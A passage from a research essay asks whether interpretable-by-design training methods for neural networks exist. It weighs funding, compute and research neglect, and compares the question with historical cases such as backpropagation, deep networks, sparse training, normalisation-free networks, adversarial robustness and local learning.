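Guide Labs raised $9.3 million in its first large funding round. Goodfire, a company that specialises in interpretability, raised $150 million in February 2026 at a valuation of $1.25 billion. Goodfire said the money was for designing models "with interpretability". That could mean using post-hoc tools to decide how to train a model, which need not make the finished model understandable, so the whole $150 million can't be counted as funding for interpretability by design.

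Grants come from very few funders. Of the 2,328 safety papers, 120 acknowledge Open Philanthropy, a large American grant-maker, and only 10 acknowledge the next most common philanthropic funder. If a few grant officers doubt a line of research, a large share of the available grants may go elsewhere, so the lack of funding does not show that many people independently judged the research unpromising.

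Both companies' funding is small compared with the cost of the largest models. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, estimates that xAI's Grok 4 cost about $490 million to train. A method that increased that cost by 1% would add $4.9 million, more than half of what Guide Labs raised in that round.

### Computing

Madsen and colleagues put the compute for training Steerling-8B at 7.6 × 10²² operations. A common rule of thumb, six operations per parameter per token, gives a similar 6.5 × 10²². The main run took 320 A100 chips about 21 days, or 161,000 chip-hours. An A100 can do at most 312 trillion operations a second, so the run achieved a little over a third of the maximum, which is plausible for a run of this size. At $2 per chip-hour, the run would have cost about $320,000, not counting salaries, trial runs or labelling. That hourly rate is close to what Epoch AI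 assumes for the newer H100 chip, so it is probably too high for an A100.

The ratio of Grok 4's compute to Steerling-8B's is about 6,600 to 1:

| Model | Training compute (operations) | Multiple of Steerling-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 7.6 × 10²² | 1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 1.6 × 10²⁵ | 210 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | 2,000 |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 6,600 |

The last three rows are estimates by outsiders. Epoch AI based its figure for Claude 3 Opus on benchmark scores, and it labels its figure for Claude Opus 4 speculative. The largest training runs have probably grown since then. According to Epoch AI, training compute for the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that continued after xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, the ratio was about 33,000 to 1 a year later. At that rate, compute takes about five and a half years to grow by a factor of 6,600.

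Steerling-8B may not be the largest training run of its kind. Anthropic's biggest model with softmax linear units had about 50 billion parameters, so by the same rule of thumb it used more compute than Steerling-8B if Anthropic trained it on more than about 250 billion tokens. Grok 4 would still have used more than a thousand times as much compute as Anthropic's model, unless Anthropic trained that model on trillions of tokens.

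A shortage of computing cannot explain why there have been so few large attempts. Lee (2025) calculated in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that the largest data centre of December 2025 could complete more than 20 runs the size of GPT-4's every month. Claude 3 Opus used about as much compute as GPT-4, so by the table's figures the same data centre could complete about 4,200 training runs the size of Steerling-8B's in a month, or one every ten minutes.

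A leading company could afford to test whether weight-sparse training works on a useful language model. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ operations to train. If the weight-sparse equivalent that OpenAI's researchers hope for needs 100 to 1,000 times as many, training it would take as much computing as 2 to 20 GPT-4-sized runs, or three days to a month of the largest data centre's time. Nobody has shown that the ratio stays the same at that size.

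### Why so few people work on it

Investors have put $150 million into one interpretability company, so plenty of people evidently expect some benefit from understanding networks. This weakens the suspicion of the commenter in the 2020 exchange that researchers stayed away because understanding a network's mechanism does little to help people use it. It doesn't explain why most people who expect a benefit try to understand networks only after training.

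Madsen and colleagues blame a widespread assumption that training a model towards a structure people can follow must make it weaker. Companies therefore train the most capable model they can and try to explain it afterwards, as if training were "a law of nature". This is close to Filan's view that the field had overlooked something. But Guide Labs sells the alternative, so it has a commercial interest in calling its competitors' practice a mistake. The assumption is also partly right, since softmax linear units, weight sparsity and strict concept bottlenecks all reduced performance at first.

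Hardware also steers research towards dense networks. In her essay *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), the computer scientist Sara Hooker argued that a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, even if it is no better than its rivals. One of her examples is neural networks, which researchers knew how to train by the 1980s but which became popular only around 2012, after people began to run them on graphics chips designed for video games. Today's AI chips suit dense networks best, and chip makers have little reason to change that because nearly all their customers train dense networks.

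This explains the neglect of sparse weights better than the neglect of concept training, because Steerling-8B, a concept-trained model, runs well on ordinary chips. Concept training needed a language model to label the data, and in 2020 no language model could do this reliably, so the method was impractical at Steerling-8B's scale.

Post-hoc research is also much easier to take part in. Anyone can download the weights of an open model and study them on a few chips. A researcher with an idea for a regulariser has to train a model to test it, and testing it on the most capable systems means persuading a company to risk hundreds of millions of dollars. Companies' promises of resources for safety have not always lasted. According to Mint, OpenAI announced a safety team in 2023 and promised to use 20% of its computing power on safety research, but the team was gone within a year.

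New researchers tend to go where someone can supervise them. Experienced supervisors are scarce in AI safety, even where there is money to hire juniors, and most of those in interpretability work on post-hoc methods. Interpretable-by-design training can therefore remain a small part of the field for years without anyone having decided that it is hopeless.

### When neglect is evidence that no method exists

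Neglect counts against existence if it is more likely when there is nothing to find. Suppose there is a probability q that researchers examined the idea properly. If they did, they gave up on it with probability h₀ if no method exists and h₁ if one does. If they did not examine it, they neglected it anyway with probability r, because of hardware, habit or lack of money. The likelihood ratio in favour of there being no method is then

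[q h₀ + (1 − q) r] / [q h₁ + (1 − q) r]

Dividing the odds of existence by this ratio gives the new odds. With h₀ at 0.8, h₁ at 0.4 and r at 0.9, the results are:

| Probability q that researchers examined the idea | Likelihood ratio | Existence, starting from 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 1.10 | 0.48 |
| 0.5 | 1.31 | 0.43 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 0.33 |

If nobody examined the idea, its neglect is not evidence against it. If researchers probably did examine it, the neglect can be stronger evidence than the failed search. Even a q of 0.2 gives a higher likelihood ratio than the 1.05 from a failed search with a 0.05 probability of detection.

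The ratio also depends on the other reasons for neglect. If r were only 0.3, a q of 0.5 would give a ratio of 1.57 instead of 1.31. When hardware and access are enough to keep people away by themselves, we have less reason to think that insight did. This is explaining away again, applied to the neglect rather than to the lack of a method.

Researchers' doubts also count as evidence only if they rest on something we have not already considered. For example, if we have already lowered p because superposition saves so many neurons, we should not lower it again because researchers avoided interpretable training for the same reason. Their neglect would add evidence if it came from experience that outsiders lack, such as unpublished failed experiments.

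Anthropic is the clearest example of neglect based on experience. After its work on softmax linear units, it moved towards explaining ordinary models with *sparse autoencoders*, separate networks that split a model's activations into a larger number of features. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken et al., 2023) describes counterexamples that persuaded the team that sparse activations were not enough to stop neurons from having several meanings. For methods that rely on sparse activations alone, q is therefore close to 1, and the decision to move on is evidence against them. It provides little evidence about sparse weights, labelled concepts or choosing better starting weights, because the counterexamples did not address those methods.

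Some leading interpretability researchers have also given up hope of completely understanding ordinary models, because they find them too complex and messy to support firm guarantees. Their judgement is informed, but it concerns models that weren't trained to be interpretable. If anything, it should make people more interested in changing how models are trained.

### What automated research could change

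Human effort grows too slowly to settle the question soon. At 21% a year, the total takes 12 years to grow tenfold. If AI systems let the same researchers do ten times as much work each year, the next tenfold increase would take about five years. With a hundred times as much work, it would take about six months. If researchers still hadn't found a method after that, their failure would be much stronger evidence that none exists than today's failure is, at least if the AI systems had tried different ideas instead of many versions of the same few.

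Transformer reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind claim their leading models have contributed to their own development. It also reports that current models can write code for alignment research under some human supervision. Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, does not think people are ready to align systems smarter than themselves. He considers it "much easier" to build a trustworthy model that does alignment research as well as people do.

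Searching for regularisers seems well suited to such a system, because small experiments need little computing. The small models in the Steerling-8B study each took at most about 3 × 10²⁰ operations to train. The largest data centre of December 2025 could train about a million models of that size in a month, each with a different penalty or starting point.

Someone would then have to work out which of the million networks people can understand. Elhage and colleagues spent a minute or two per neuron in their work on softmax linear units. At that rate, rating 60 neurons in each of a million networks would take at least a million hours, or about 500 working years. That matches the high estimate for all the work on interpretability by design so far, and the raters would learn only whether the neurons looked readable.

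A language model could do the judging, as in several of the newer studies, but a search over a million penalties will also find some that the model wrongly judges successful, just as gradient descent lowered the clusterability penalty by rescaling weights. In the earlier example, the chances that someone tries a method, recognises that it works and publishes it were 0.5, 0.8 and 0.7. Making the first step certain raises the detection probability from 0.28 to 0.56. If many false successes also cut the chance of recognition from 0.8 to 0.4, the detection probability would stay at 0.28.

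## Similar claims in machine learning that were overturned

At least four times since the 1960s, neural network researchers lacked a training method, came to doubt that they would ever have one, and then found it. Because all four cases ended in success, they are useful for seeing what earlier searches missed and why, but not for estimating how often such doubts are right.

### Many-layered networks

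The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt introduced the *perceptron*, an early neural network, in the late 1950s. It computes many simple features φ of a picture, gives each a weight α, and answers yes if the weighted total is above a threshold θ:

Σ α_φ φ(X) > θ

Rosenblatt's rule for training perceptrons adjusted the weights after each mistake, and it was certain to find correct weights if any existed. But it could adjust only one layer of weights, and for some tasks no correct weights exist. One such task is *exclusive or* (XOR), where the answer is yes if exactly one of two inputs is on. A perceptron answers yes when the weights of the inputs that are on add up to more than a threshold. To get XOR right, each weight must exceed the threshold by itself, and the threshold cannot be negative, since the answer is no when both inputs are off. The two weights together then also exceed the threshold,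 so the perceptron wrongly answers yes when both inputs are on.

Minsky and Papert (1969) proved much more general limits in *Perceptrons*. One theorem shows that a perceptron cannot always tell whether a figure is all in one piece if each of its features depends on only a small region of the picture. Take a long figure in two pieces, drawn so that changing the shape of either end alone joins the pieces, but changing both ends leaves them separate. Suppose the weighted total for the original figure is 1 below the threshold for classifying a figure as connected. To classify the joined figures correctly, changing the left end must add more than 1 to the total, and so must changing the right end. No feature depends on both ends, so changing both adds both amounts. This brings the total to more than 1 above the threshold, and the perceptron wrongly classifies the two-piece figure as connected.

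These proofs do not cover networks with several layers of adjustable weights. Minsky and Papert offered only an opinion about those, near the end of the book. They saw no reason to suppose that the perceptron's virtues would carry over to many layers, and called it an important research problem to explain or reject "our intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile". They added that someone might discover a powerful convergence theorem (a proof that training always reaches a solution) or a profound reason why there was none.

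Researchers did not doubt that suitable many-layered networks existed, but they lacked a procedure for finding the weights. For XOR, one extra *hidden* unit between the inputs and the output is enough. It turns on only when both inputs are on, and then subtracts 2 from the output unit's total. That total is 1 when one input is on and 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 when both are, so a threshold of 0.5 gives the right answers. In *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation*, Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1985) credit Minsky and Papert themselves with pointing out that enough hidden units can support any mapping from inputs to outputs.

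### The search before 1969

Researchers had already been looking for that procedure for years. *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991) quotes a 1961 review which reported that nobody had discovered general criteria for teaching the intermediate layers. In 1962, Rosenblatt included an efficient training scheme for the earlier layers in his list of open problems. He had steady funding for his work on perceptrons, with the US Office of Naval Research supporting programmes in Buffalo and Ithaca (Rosenblatt, 1962).

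Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford tried a rule of thumb for training networks with more than one layer. When the network made a mistake, they changed the first-layer units that needed the smallest adjustment to correct it, and turned to the second layer only if that failed. This worked in experiments on a network of four units, but the group never found a general rule. Widrow told Olazaran that they "tried, and tried, and tried, but never succeeded". By about 1965 his training rule for single units was working well in adaptive antennas, and he moved to that work. A group at the Stanford Research Institute also gave up neural networks around 1965 or 1966, as its funding ran out, though Nils Nilsson, one of its leading members, still thought they would be useful some day.

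Minsky and Papert estimated that as many as a hundred groups had experimented with perceptrons and related machines, with generally disappointing results. But the main machines of the period used units that were either fully on or fully off. A small change to a weight deep inside a network of such units usually doesn't change the output, so it doesn't show which way to move the weight. Tree regularisation later ran into the same difficulty. However many groups tried to train these networks, their failures were weak evidence about whether networks of other units could be trained.

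### Backpropagation

Rumelhart and colleagues replaced the switch with a smooth curve, the logistic function, whose output o rises gradually from 0 to 1. Its slope is o(1 − o), so the effect of every weight on the error can be calculated. Their method, *backpropagation*, first runs the network forwards to get its answer. It then works backwards from the output, giving each unit an error signal δ. For an output unit with target t, and for a hidden unit j that feeds later units k through weights w, the signals are

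δ_output = (t − o) o(1 − o)

δ_j = o_j(1 − o_j) Σ_k δ_k w_kj

Each weight then changes by η δ o, where δ is the error signal of the receiving unit, o is the output of the sending unit, and η sets the step size. Suppose the output unit gives 0.6 when the target is 1. Its error signal is 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.096. A hidden unit with an output of 0.5, connected to it by a weight of 3, has an error signal of 0.25 × 0.096 × 3 = 0.072. If η is 0.5 and the hidden unit receives an input of 1, the weight on that input rises by 0.036. The backward pass takes about as much calculation as the forward pass.

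The main worry was that training would get stuck in a *local minimum*, where every small change to the weights increases the error even though better weights exist elsewhere. Rumelhart and colleagues trained networks on XOR hundreds of times and got stuck only twice, both times in networks with two hidden units. Adding hidden units also made training faster, reducing the average number of presentations of the patterns from about 245 with two hidden units to about 120 with 32. On the harder task of deciding whether the number of active inputs is odd, networks learned to count. In one solution for four inputs, the number of hidden units that turned on equalled the number of inputs that were off.

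Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams concluded that Minsky and Papert's pessimism about learning in many-layered networks was misplaced. The method, back-propagation, became widely known through a book chapter and a short paper in Nature, *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (1986). Rumelhart and colleagues did not have the convergence theorem that Minsky and Papert had hoped for, and they said that the method does not guarantee a solution, but it works well in practice.

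### A disputed history

Olazaran disputes that *Perceptrons* killed research on neural networks, which is the first half of a popular story in which backpropagation later revived the field. Two of the main American groups had turned to other work several years before the book appeared, and researchers already knew about the limits of a single layer. Rosenblatt's colleague David Block complained in 1970 that Minsky and Papert had treated the first stage of the programme as if it were the final one. In Olazaran's view, people came to believe the book had refuted the whole approach only after the approach's proponents had run out of support. Papert (1988) agreed that people had read the book as proof that neural networks were dead, although it had shown much less.

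The date of the solution is also disputed. Rumelhart and colleagues noted that David Parker and Yann Le Cun had independently worked on similar methods by 1985, but the underlying calculation is older. Seppo Linnainmaa, a Finnish mathematician, published an efficient way to pass derivatives backwards through a computation in 1970, though he did not apply it to neural networks. Paul Werbos described its use for training models in his 1974 doctoral thesis. The essential calculation was therefore in print a year after *Perceptrons*, but for much of the next sixteen years the people who needed it did not know about it. In the earlier breakdown of the detection probability, the weak step here was recognition.

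### Deep networks

Backpropagation could train a network with one or two hidden layers, but adding more layers often made the results worse. Xavier Glorot and Yoshua Bengio wrote in *Understanding the Difficulty of Training Deep Feedforward Neural Networks* (2010) that nobody appeared to have successfully trained networks with many layers before 2006. The best-known obstacle was the *vanishing gradient*, which Sepp Hochreiter analysed in 1991. This problem follows from the formula for a hidden unit's error signal.

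The slope o(1 − o) is largest when o is 0.5, where it equals 0.25. In a chain of units joined by weights of 1, the error signal therefore shrinks by at least a factor of four at every layer. After ten layers it is at most

0.25¹⁰ ≈ 0.00000095

or about a millionth of its original size, so the first layers hardly learn. Weights of 4 would keep the signal steady as long as every unit stayed at 0.5. If the outputs drift to 0.9, the slope is 0.09 and each layer multiplies the signal by 0.36, which leaves about 1/27,000 after ten layers. With weights of 8 and outputs of 0.5, the signal doubles at each layer and grows about a thousandfold.

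Geoffrey Hinton, Simon Osindero and Yee-Whye Teh found a way around this in *A Fast Learning Algorithm for Deep Belief Nets* (2006). They trained one layer at a time, without labels, to model the patterns it received from the layer below, and then trained the whole network for its task. This *layerwise pretraining* gave the early layers useful weights before any error signal had to reach them.

Within a few years it turned out that much simpler changes were enough. Glorot and Bengio studied how the spread of the starting weights affects signals. If each unit has n inputs and the weights have variance v, a layer multiplies the variance of the signal by about nv, as long as the units' slopes are close to 1. A common recipe drew weights evenly from the range between −1/√n and 1/√n. Their variance is 1/(3n), so each layer cuts the variance of the signal to a third, and after ten layers the signal's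 typical size is 1/243 of what it was. Glorot and Bengio chose the variance

v = 2/(n_in + n_out)

where n_in and n_out are the numbers of units in the two layers that the weights connect. For layers of equal width this makes nv equal to 1, and the signal keeps its size in both directions.

Another change was to use *rectified linear units*, which output max(0, x) and so have a slope of 1 when active. In *Deep Sparse Rectifier Neural Networks* (2011), Glorot, Antoine Bordes and Bengio reported that networks of these units could do as well without pretraining as with it when they had plenty of labelled data.

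Depth still caused trouble beyond about twenty layers. Kaiming He and colleagues showed in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015) that a plain network of 56 layers fitted its training data worse than one of 20. Yet the deeper network must have had settings at least as good, because it could copy the 20 layers and let the other 36 pass the signal on unchanged. Gradient descent was failing to find a solution that a simple argument proved to exist. Their remedy was the *residual connection*, which adds a block's input to its output:

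y = x + f(x)

A residual block outputs x + f(x), so it passes its input on unchanged if f is zero, which makes doing nothing easy to learn. Its slope is 1 + f′(x), which stays near 1 when f′(x) is tiny. Kaiming He and colleagues used these blocks to train networks of 152 layers on photographs. They did not think vanishing gradients explained why their plain networks, which lacked the added x, had failed, because those networks already contained layers that kept the signals at a usable size.

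Some researchers question whether deep networks were ever as hard to train as people believed. Le Cun had been training networks with several layers of shared weights to read digits since 1989, and Alexey Ivakhnenko had trained deep networks layer by layer in the Soviet Union around 1970. In *Deep, Big, Simple Neural Nets for Handwritten Digit Recognition* (2010), Dan Cireşan and colleagues reached an error rate of 0.35% on a standard set of digits using ordinary backpropagation with no pretraining. Their main advantages were fast graphics chips and large numbers of slightly distorted training images. For tasks like this one, people may have mistaken a shortage of computing power for the lack of a training method.

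### Sparse networks from scratch

Engineers can often prune 90% of a trained network's weights with little loss of accuracy. Training the smaller network from the start would take less compute, but it usually produced worse results. Hao Li and colleagues suggested in *Pruning Filters for Efficient ConvNets* (2016) that this might be because networks with a small capacity are difficult to train.

Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin gave a different explanation in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2018). They trained a dense network, pruned it, and reset the remaining weights to their original random values. After retraining, small image classifiers with 10% to 20% of their weights, sometimes fewer, matched the full network's accuracy without needing more training steps. With new random values, the same sparse networks learned more slowly and ended up less accurate. Frankle and Carbin compared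 the successful combinations of connections and starting values to winning lottery tickets. For larger networks, researchers later had to reset the weights to their values from early in training.

"The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis" refuted the claim that sparse networks cannot be trained on their own. It was not yet a useful method, because finding a winning ticket, a sparse subnetwork that trains well alone, required training the dense network first. The penalty ‖θ − θ*‖² has the same defect, since it leads training to an understandable network θ* only if someone already has θ*.

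In *The Difficulty of Training Sparse Neural Networks* (2019), Utku Evci and colleagues studied why training sparse networks fails. Using a large image classifier, they compared a good sparse solution, found by pruning, with a worse one, found by training a sparse network directly. The loss fell all the way along a straight line from the starting weights to the good solution, yet gradient descent did not reach it. They could find no downhill path from the worse solution to the good one as long as the missing weights stayed at zero, but they found one every time when the path could pass through dense networks. Extra weights seem to help training escape places where a sparse network would get stuck, even if the final network does not need them.

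*RigL*, which Evci and other colleagues published in *Rigging the Lottery* (2019), uses this without ever training a dense network. It keeps the number of nonzero weights fixed but changes which weights are nonzero. At regular intervals it removes the smallest weights and adds the same number of new connections where the gradient is largest, which is where a new weight would reduce the loss fastest. The new weights start at zero, so adding them does not change the network's output.

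| Image classifier (ResNet-50) on ImageNet | Accuracy, to the nearest percentage point |
|---|---|
| Dense | 77% |
| 80% zeros, fixed random pattern | 71% |
| 80% zeros, pruned from a dense network | 76% |
| 80% zeros, RigL | 75% |
| 80% zeros, RigL, trained five times as long | 77% |

Some researchers had doubted the pessimistic view before RigL. In 2017, Decebal Mocanu and colleagues were already replacing small weights with new ones in random positions. In *Rethinking the Value of Network Pruning* (2018), Zhuang Liu and colleagues found that networks with whole groups of neurons removed often trained just as well from fresh random weights. On ImageNet, however, networks with individual weights removed did worse when trained this way.

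The question is largely settled for image classifiers in which 80% or 90% of the weights are zero, though training them takes longer. It remains open at the much greater sparsity that Gao and colleagues at OpenAI used for interpretability. Such networks can be trained, but nobody has shown how to do it without a lot of compute.

### Networks without normalisation

In 2015, Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy introduced batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's activations to have a standard average and spread across each batch of training examples. It made training so much faster and more stable that nearly every deep network soon used it or a similar method, such as the layer normalisation in language models. Researchers came to regard normalisation as essential for very deep networks, more out of habit than because anyone had set out to prove it, and few people searched for an alternative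 while it worked.

There was a real problem behind the habit. At the start of training, a residual block adds a random f(x) to x. If the two are uncorrelated and have the same variance, each block doubles the variance of the signal, and fifty blocks multiply it by

2⁵⁰ ≈ 10¹⁵

Normalisation stops this growth, but so can a better choice of starting weights. In *Fixup Initialization* (2019), Hongyi Zhang, Yann Dauphin and Tengyu Ma set the last layer of every block's f to zero, so that each block begins by passing its input on unchanged. They reduced the other starting weights inside the blocks by a factor of

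L^(−1/(2m−2))

where L is the number of blocks and m is the number of layers in each. With 100 blocks of two layers, the factor is 0.1. They also added a few single adjustable numbers to each block. Training was then stable even with 10,000 layers.

Fixup did not quite match the best normalised image classifiers. Andrew Brock and colleagues closed that gap in *High-Performance Large-Scale Image Recognition Without Normalization* (2021). They trained their networks, called NFNets, with a method that limits each training step by shrinking a unit's gradient when it is too large relative to the unit's weights. One NFNet matched a leading normalised classifier, and each of its training steps was up to 8.7 times faster.

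Transformers came later. Jiachen Zhu and colleagues noticed that layer normalisation in trained transformers often acts like an S-shaped curve, which leaves moderate values almost in proportion and squashes extreme ones. In *Transformers without Normalization* (2025) they replaced it with such a curve, which they called Dynamic Tanh:

DyT(x) = γ tanh(αx) + β

where α, β and γ are learned. With α at 0.5, and γ and β at 1 and 0, an input of 1 gives 0.46 and an input of 10 gives 0.9999. Unlike normalisation, the function needs no averages over other activations. Transformers that used it performed about as well as normalised ones in most tests, including language models with up to 70 billion parameters. It did much worse as a direct replacement for batch normalisation in older image classifiers, so the substitute depends on the type of network.

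### Effort, duration and the source of the solution

| What people lacked | Search before the solution | How long the doubt lasted | Where the solution came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training for many-layered networks | Up to a hundred perceptron groups, mostly using on-off units | 17 years from *Perceptrons*, about 25 from the first published doubts | Smooth units and a calculation already known elsewhere |
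| Training for deep networks | A small field from the late 1980s | About 20 years | Pretraining, then better starting weights, units and connections, with faster chips |
| Direct training of sparse networks | Several groups working on pruning | About 4 years | Letting the pattern of connections change during training |
| Deep training without normalisation | Little, since normalisation worked | 4 years for stable training, 10 for large transformers | Starting weights, smaller steps and a simpler function |

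The durations are approximate, because each depends on whose doubt counts as the first and which success counts as the solution.

The search for training methods that are interpretable by design resembles the searches in these cases. Few people have worked on it, many of their attempts share assumptions, and a rival approach offers quicker rewards, as adaptive antennas did for Widrow. The solutions in these cases also involved kinds of changes that researchers on interpretable training have barely explored. Better starting weights helped with depth and replaced normalisation, and RigL changed the rule for updating connections. The grid of published interpretability methods has one entry in the column for such changes. If a hundred groups could miss backpropagation because they used on-off units, a few hundred person-years spent mainly on sparsity and penalties could also miss a working method.

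The resemblance is weaker on the question of existence, because in all four cases people had good reason to believe that the network they wanted was possible. Hidden units could represent any mapping, a 56-layer network could copy a 20-layer one, and pruning had already produced accurate sparse networks. Normalised networks had shown that very deep models could work, and after training, batch normalisation reduces to fixed multiplications and additions that engineers can fold into the weights. People lacked only a way of reaching such networks. The same is true of understandable networks for a few toy tasks, but nobody has found an understandable language model by any means, so there is no counterpart to the pruned network in the experiments of Evci and colleagues.

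Success was also easy to recognise. Researchers could check whether a network trained with backpropagation solved XOR, and they can compare a sparse classifier's accuracy on ImageNet with a dense one's. Thousands of researchers could try small changes and keep whatever lowered the error, which is how new ways of setting starting weights and rectified linear units spread within a few years. Interpretability has no comparable measure, so someone who found the right regulariser for it might abandon it without realising that it worked.

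Minsky and Papert complained that perceptron experiments ignored limits that would appear as soon as a small model grew to a useful size. The complaint was fair at the time. Larger perceptrons did not fix the problem, and the networks that eventually grew to a useful size had different units and a different training rule. Brain-inspired modular training has produced tidy toy networks, and it may or may not work on larger ones. Even if it fails on language models, a modified version may succeed.

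## Similar claims in machine learning that still stand

Researchers have still not found some methods, despite far more work than anyone has put into interpretable training. Nobody can train an image classifier that resists deliberate tampering and is as accurate as an ordinary one. No alternative has replaced backpropagation for training large language models, or attention in the best models with published designs. In each case, researchers have achieved something weaker than the goal.

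### Adversarial robustness

In 2013 researchers discovered that changes too small for a person to notice can make an accurate image classifier give a wrong answer. The altered picture is called an *adversarial example*. It is an input x′ such that

‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε and f(x′) ≠ y

where x is the original picture, y its correct label, f the classifier and ε the largest change allowed. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, attackers may usually change each colour value by up to 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255. A classifier's *robust accuracy* is the share of test pictures it still labels correctly under attack.

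Few problems in machine learning have attracted more work than adversarial examples. A reading list by Carlini (2018), last updated in November 2019, linked to more than 1,000 papers on them. According to Waseda University's *New pages*, the full list had 13,697 entries when it stopped updating in September 2025. The rough estimate for interpretability by design was 66 papers at three conferences. The counts cover different venues, but that cannot explain a 200-fold difference.

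The main defence is *adversarial training*, which looks for weights θ that solve

min over θ of the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ; x + δ, y) ]

For each picture, the computer first searches for the change δ that raises the loss L the most. It then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the changed picture.

Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared 186 robust classifiers with ordinary ones. The most robust classifier on CIFAR-10 labels 75.28% of pictures correctly under attack and 93.6% of untouched pictures correctly. The best ordinary classifier labels 99.5% of untouched pictures correctly, so the robust one makes about 13 times as many mistakes on them. Differences in design explain part of this gap. Robust classifiers on CIFAR-10 were on average 7.6 percentage points less accurate on untouched pictures than ordinary classifiers of the same or a similar design.

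Published results long overstated how well defences against adversarial examples worked. Attackers usually find these examples by following the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. If a defence first rounds the colour values, that gradient is zero almost everywhere and the attack fails, even though changes that fool the model still exist. An attacker who knows about the rounding can find them by replacing it with a smooth approximation. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner found that seven of nine defences from one conference relied on unhelpful gradients of this kind. They broke six completely and the other partly. They argued that every defence should be tested with an *adaptive attack*, designed after the defence is complete and with full knowledge of it.

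Carlini and others then examined thirteen defences whose developers had tried adaptive attacks, and broke those too. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) reports that most of the defences did not make their classifiers even partly more robust. It also points out that one of the developers' attacks, which averaged the changes to the input produced by several ineffective attacks, would have been stronger if it had averaged the gradient at every step. In a larger test, summarised in *Auto-ART* (2026), Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein applied a standard set of four attacks to more than 50 defended models. They often found that the original papers had overstated robustness by more than ten percentage points.

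For years, researchers in this field accepted methods that did not work, even though a single altered picture can show that a classifier can be fooled. Interpretability researchers have no equally simple way to refute a claim of understanding, and the pruned circuits that performed a nonsensical task show that these researchers can be misled in a similar way.

### Whether the robustness gap is unavoidable

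For some kinds of data, high accuracy and robustness are incompatible. Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues proved this in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018), using an example with one strong feature and many weak ones. The strong feature is 1 or −1 and matches the correct label 95% of the time. Suppose there are also 1,000 weak features, each following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0.1 or −0.1, depending on the label. The average of the weak features gives the right label 99.9% of the time. But an attacker who can shift every feature by 0.2 can reverse all their means, and the average is then wrong 99.9% of the time. Shifts this small cannot reverse the strong feature, but a classifier that uses only that feature is wrong 5% of the time even without an attack.

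Tsipras and colleagues showed that, in this example, any classifier with an error rate of δ on untouched data has a robust accuracy of at most 19δ. A classifier that is right 99% of the time on untouched data is therefore right at most 19% of the time under attack.

For photographs, a classifier may be able to be both accurate and robust. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020), Yao-Yuan Yang and colleagues measured the distances between CIFAR-10 pictures from different classes. Even the closest two differ in at least one colour value by about 0.21 of the full scale, nearly seven times the attacker's limit of 0.031. An attacker could alter both pictures by the full limit without making them the same, so some function labels all these pictures correctly and robustly. The result does not show that training can find such a function or that one would work on new pictures.

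Human accuracy gives a rough upper limit on what is possible. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson et al., 2024) estimates that human accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 pictures levels off near 90%, because some attacks change what the picture appears to show. That is still well above 75%, so a robust and accurate classifier is probably possible, but a very large search has not produced a way to train one.

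### Training without backpropagation

In backpropagation, an early layer cannot update its weights until the error signal has travelled back through every later layer, and the computer has to store the layer's activations in the meantime. *Local learning* avoids the wait by dividing the network into modules that each learn from their own predictions. Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SOLO*, used it to train language models with up to 2 billion parameters. Each module k passes its output h_k to the next module and also makes its own prediction of the next token:

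z_k = τ_k W̄ φ_k(h_k)

Here z_k is a list of scores for all possible tokens, φ_k is a small extra network and τ_k is an adjustable scale. W̄ is a copy of the complete network's output weights from the previous training step. The loss on z_k trains only module k, φ_k and τ_k, so no gradient passes between modules. The copied weights still give the earlier modules some information about what the last module has learned.

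Earlier forms of local learning gave each module its own output weights. They performed nearly as well as backpropagation on image classification, but sharing the output weights made a clear difference for language models, which have to choose among tens of thousands of tokens. The table shows *perplexity*, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better.

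| Parameters | Backpropagation | Local learning, two modules | Local learning, four modules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 340 million | 28.04 | 29.05 | 31.19 |
| 1.3 billion | 21.61 | 22.29 | 23.59 |
| 2 billion | 20.93 | 21.57 | 22.21 |

On six standard tests, the largest model with two modules averaged 45.8%, compared with 46.1% for backpropagation. When Yin and colleagues spread a different, 96-layer model over eight chips, local learning cut peak activation memory from 17.4 to 2.5 gigabytes, which is a practical reason to want the method.

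However, each module still uses backpropagation across its own layers, of which there are 6 or 12 in these 24-layer models. Using eight modules would reduce that to three, but the extra networks would add 89% to the compute per token in the smallest model. Training the largest model took only about 1.8 × 10²⁰ operations (by the usual rule of six per parameter per token), roughly 1/400 of what Steerling-8B used. Yin and colleagues did not test long texts, mixtures of experts or the further training that turns a language model into an assistant.

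Methods that use no gradients are much further behind. *Beyond Backpropagation* (2026) describes a small transformer trained to predict Shakespeare one character at a time, using a Monte Carlo method, which relies on random trials. After 48 hours of training, it correctly predicted 47% of the characters in new text and wrote phrases such as "er will made to so hand and speak and it."

This weakness arises because testing a random change to the weights shows only how much the loss changes in one direction, while a single backward pass gives the slope for every weight. In a network with 2 billion weights, a random direction is almost perpendicular to the steepest one, with a cosine of about 1/45,000. Local learning avoids this problem by still using gradients but passing them through fewer layers.

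### Language models without attention

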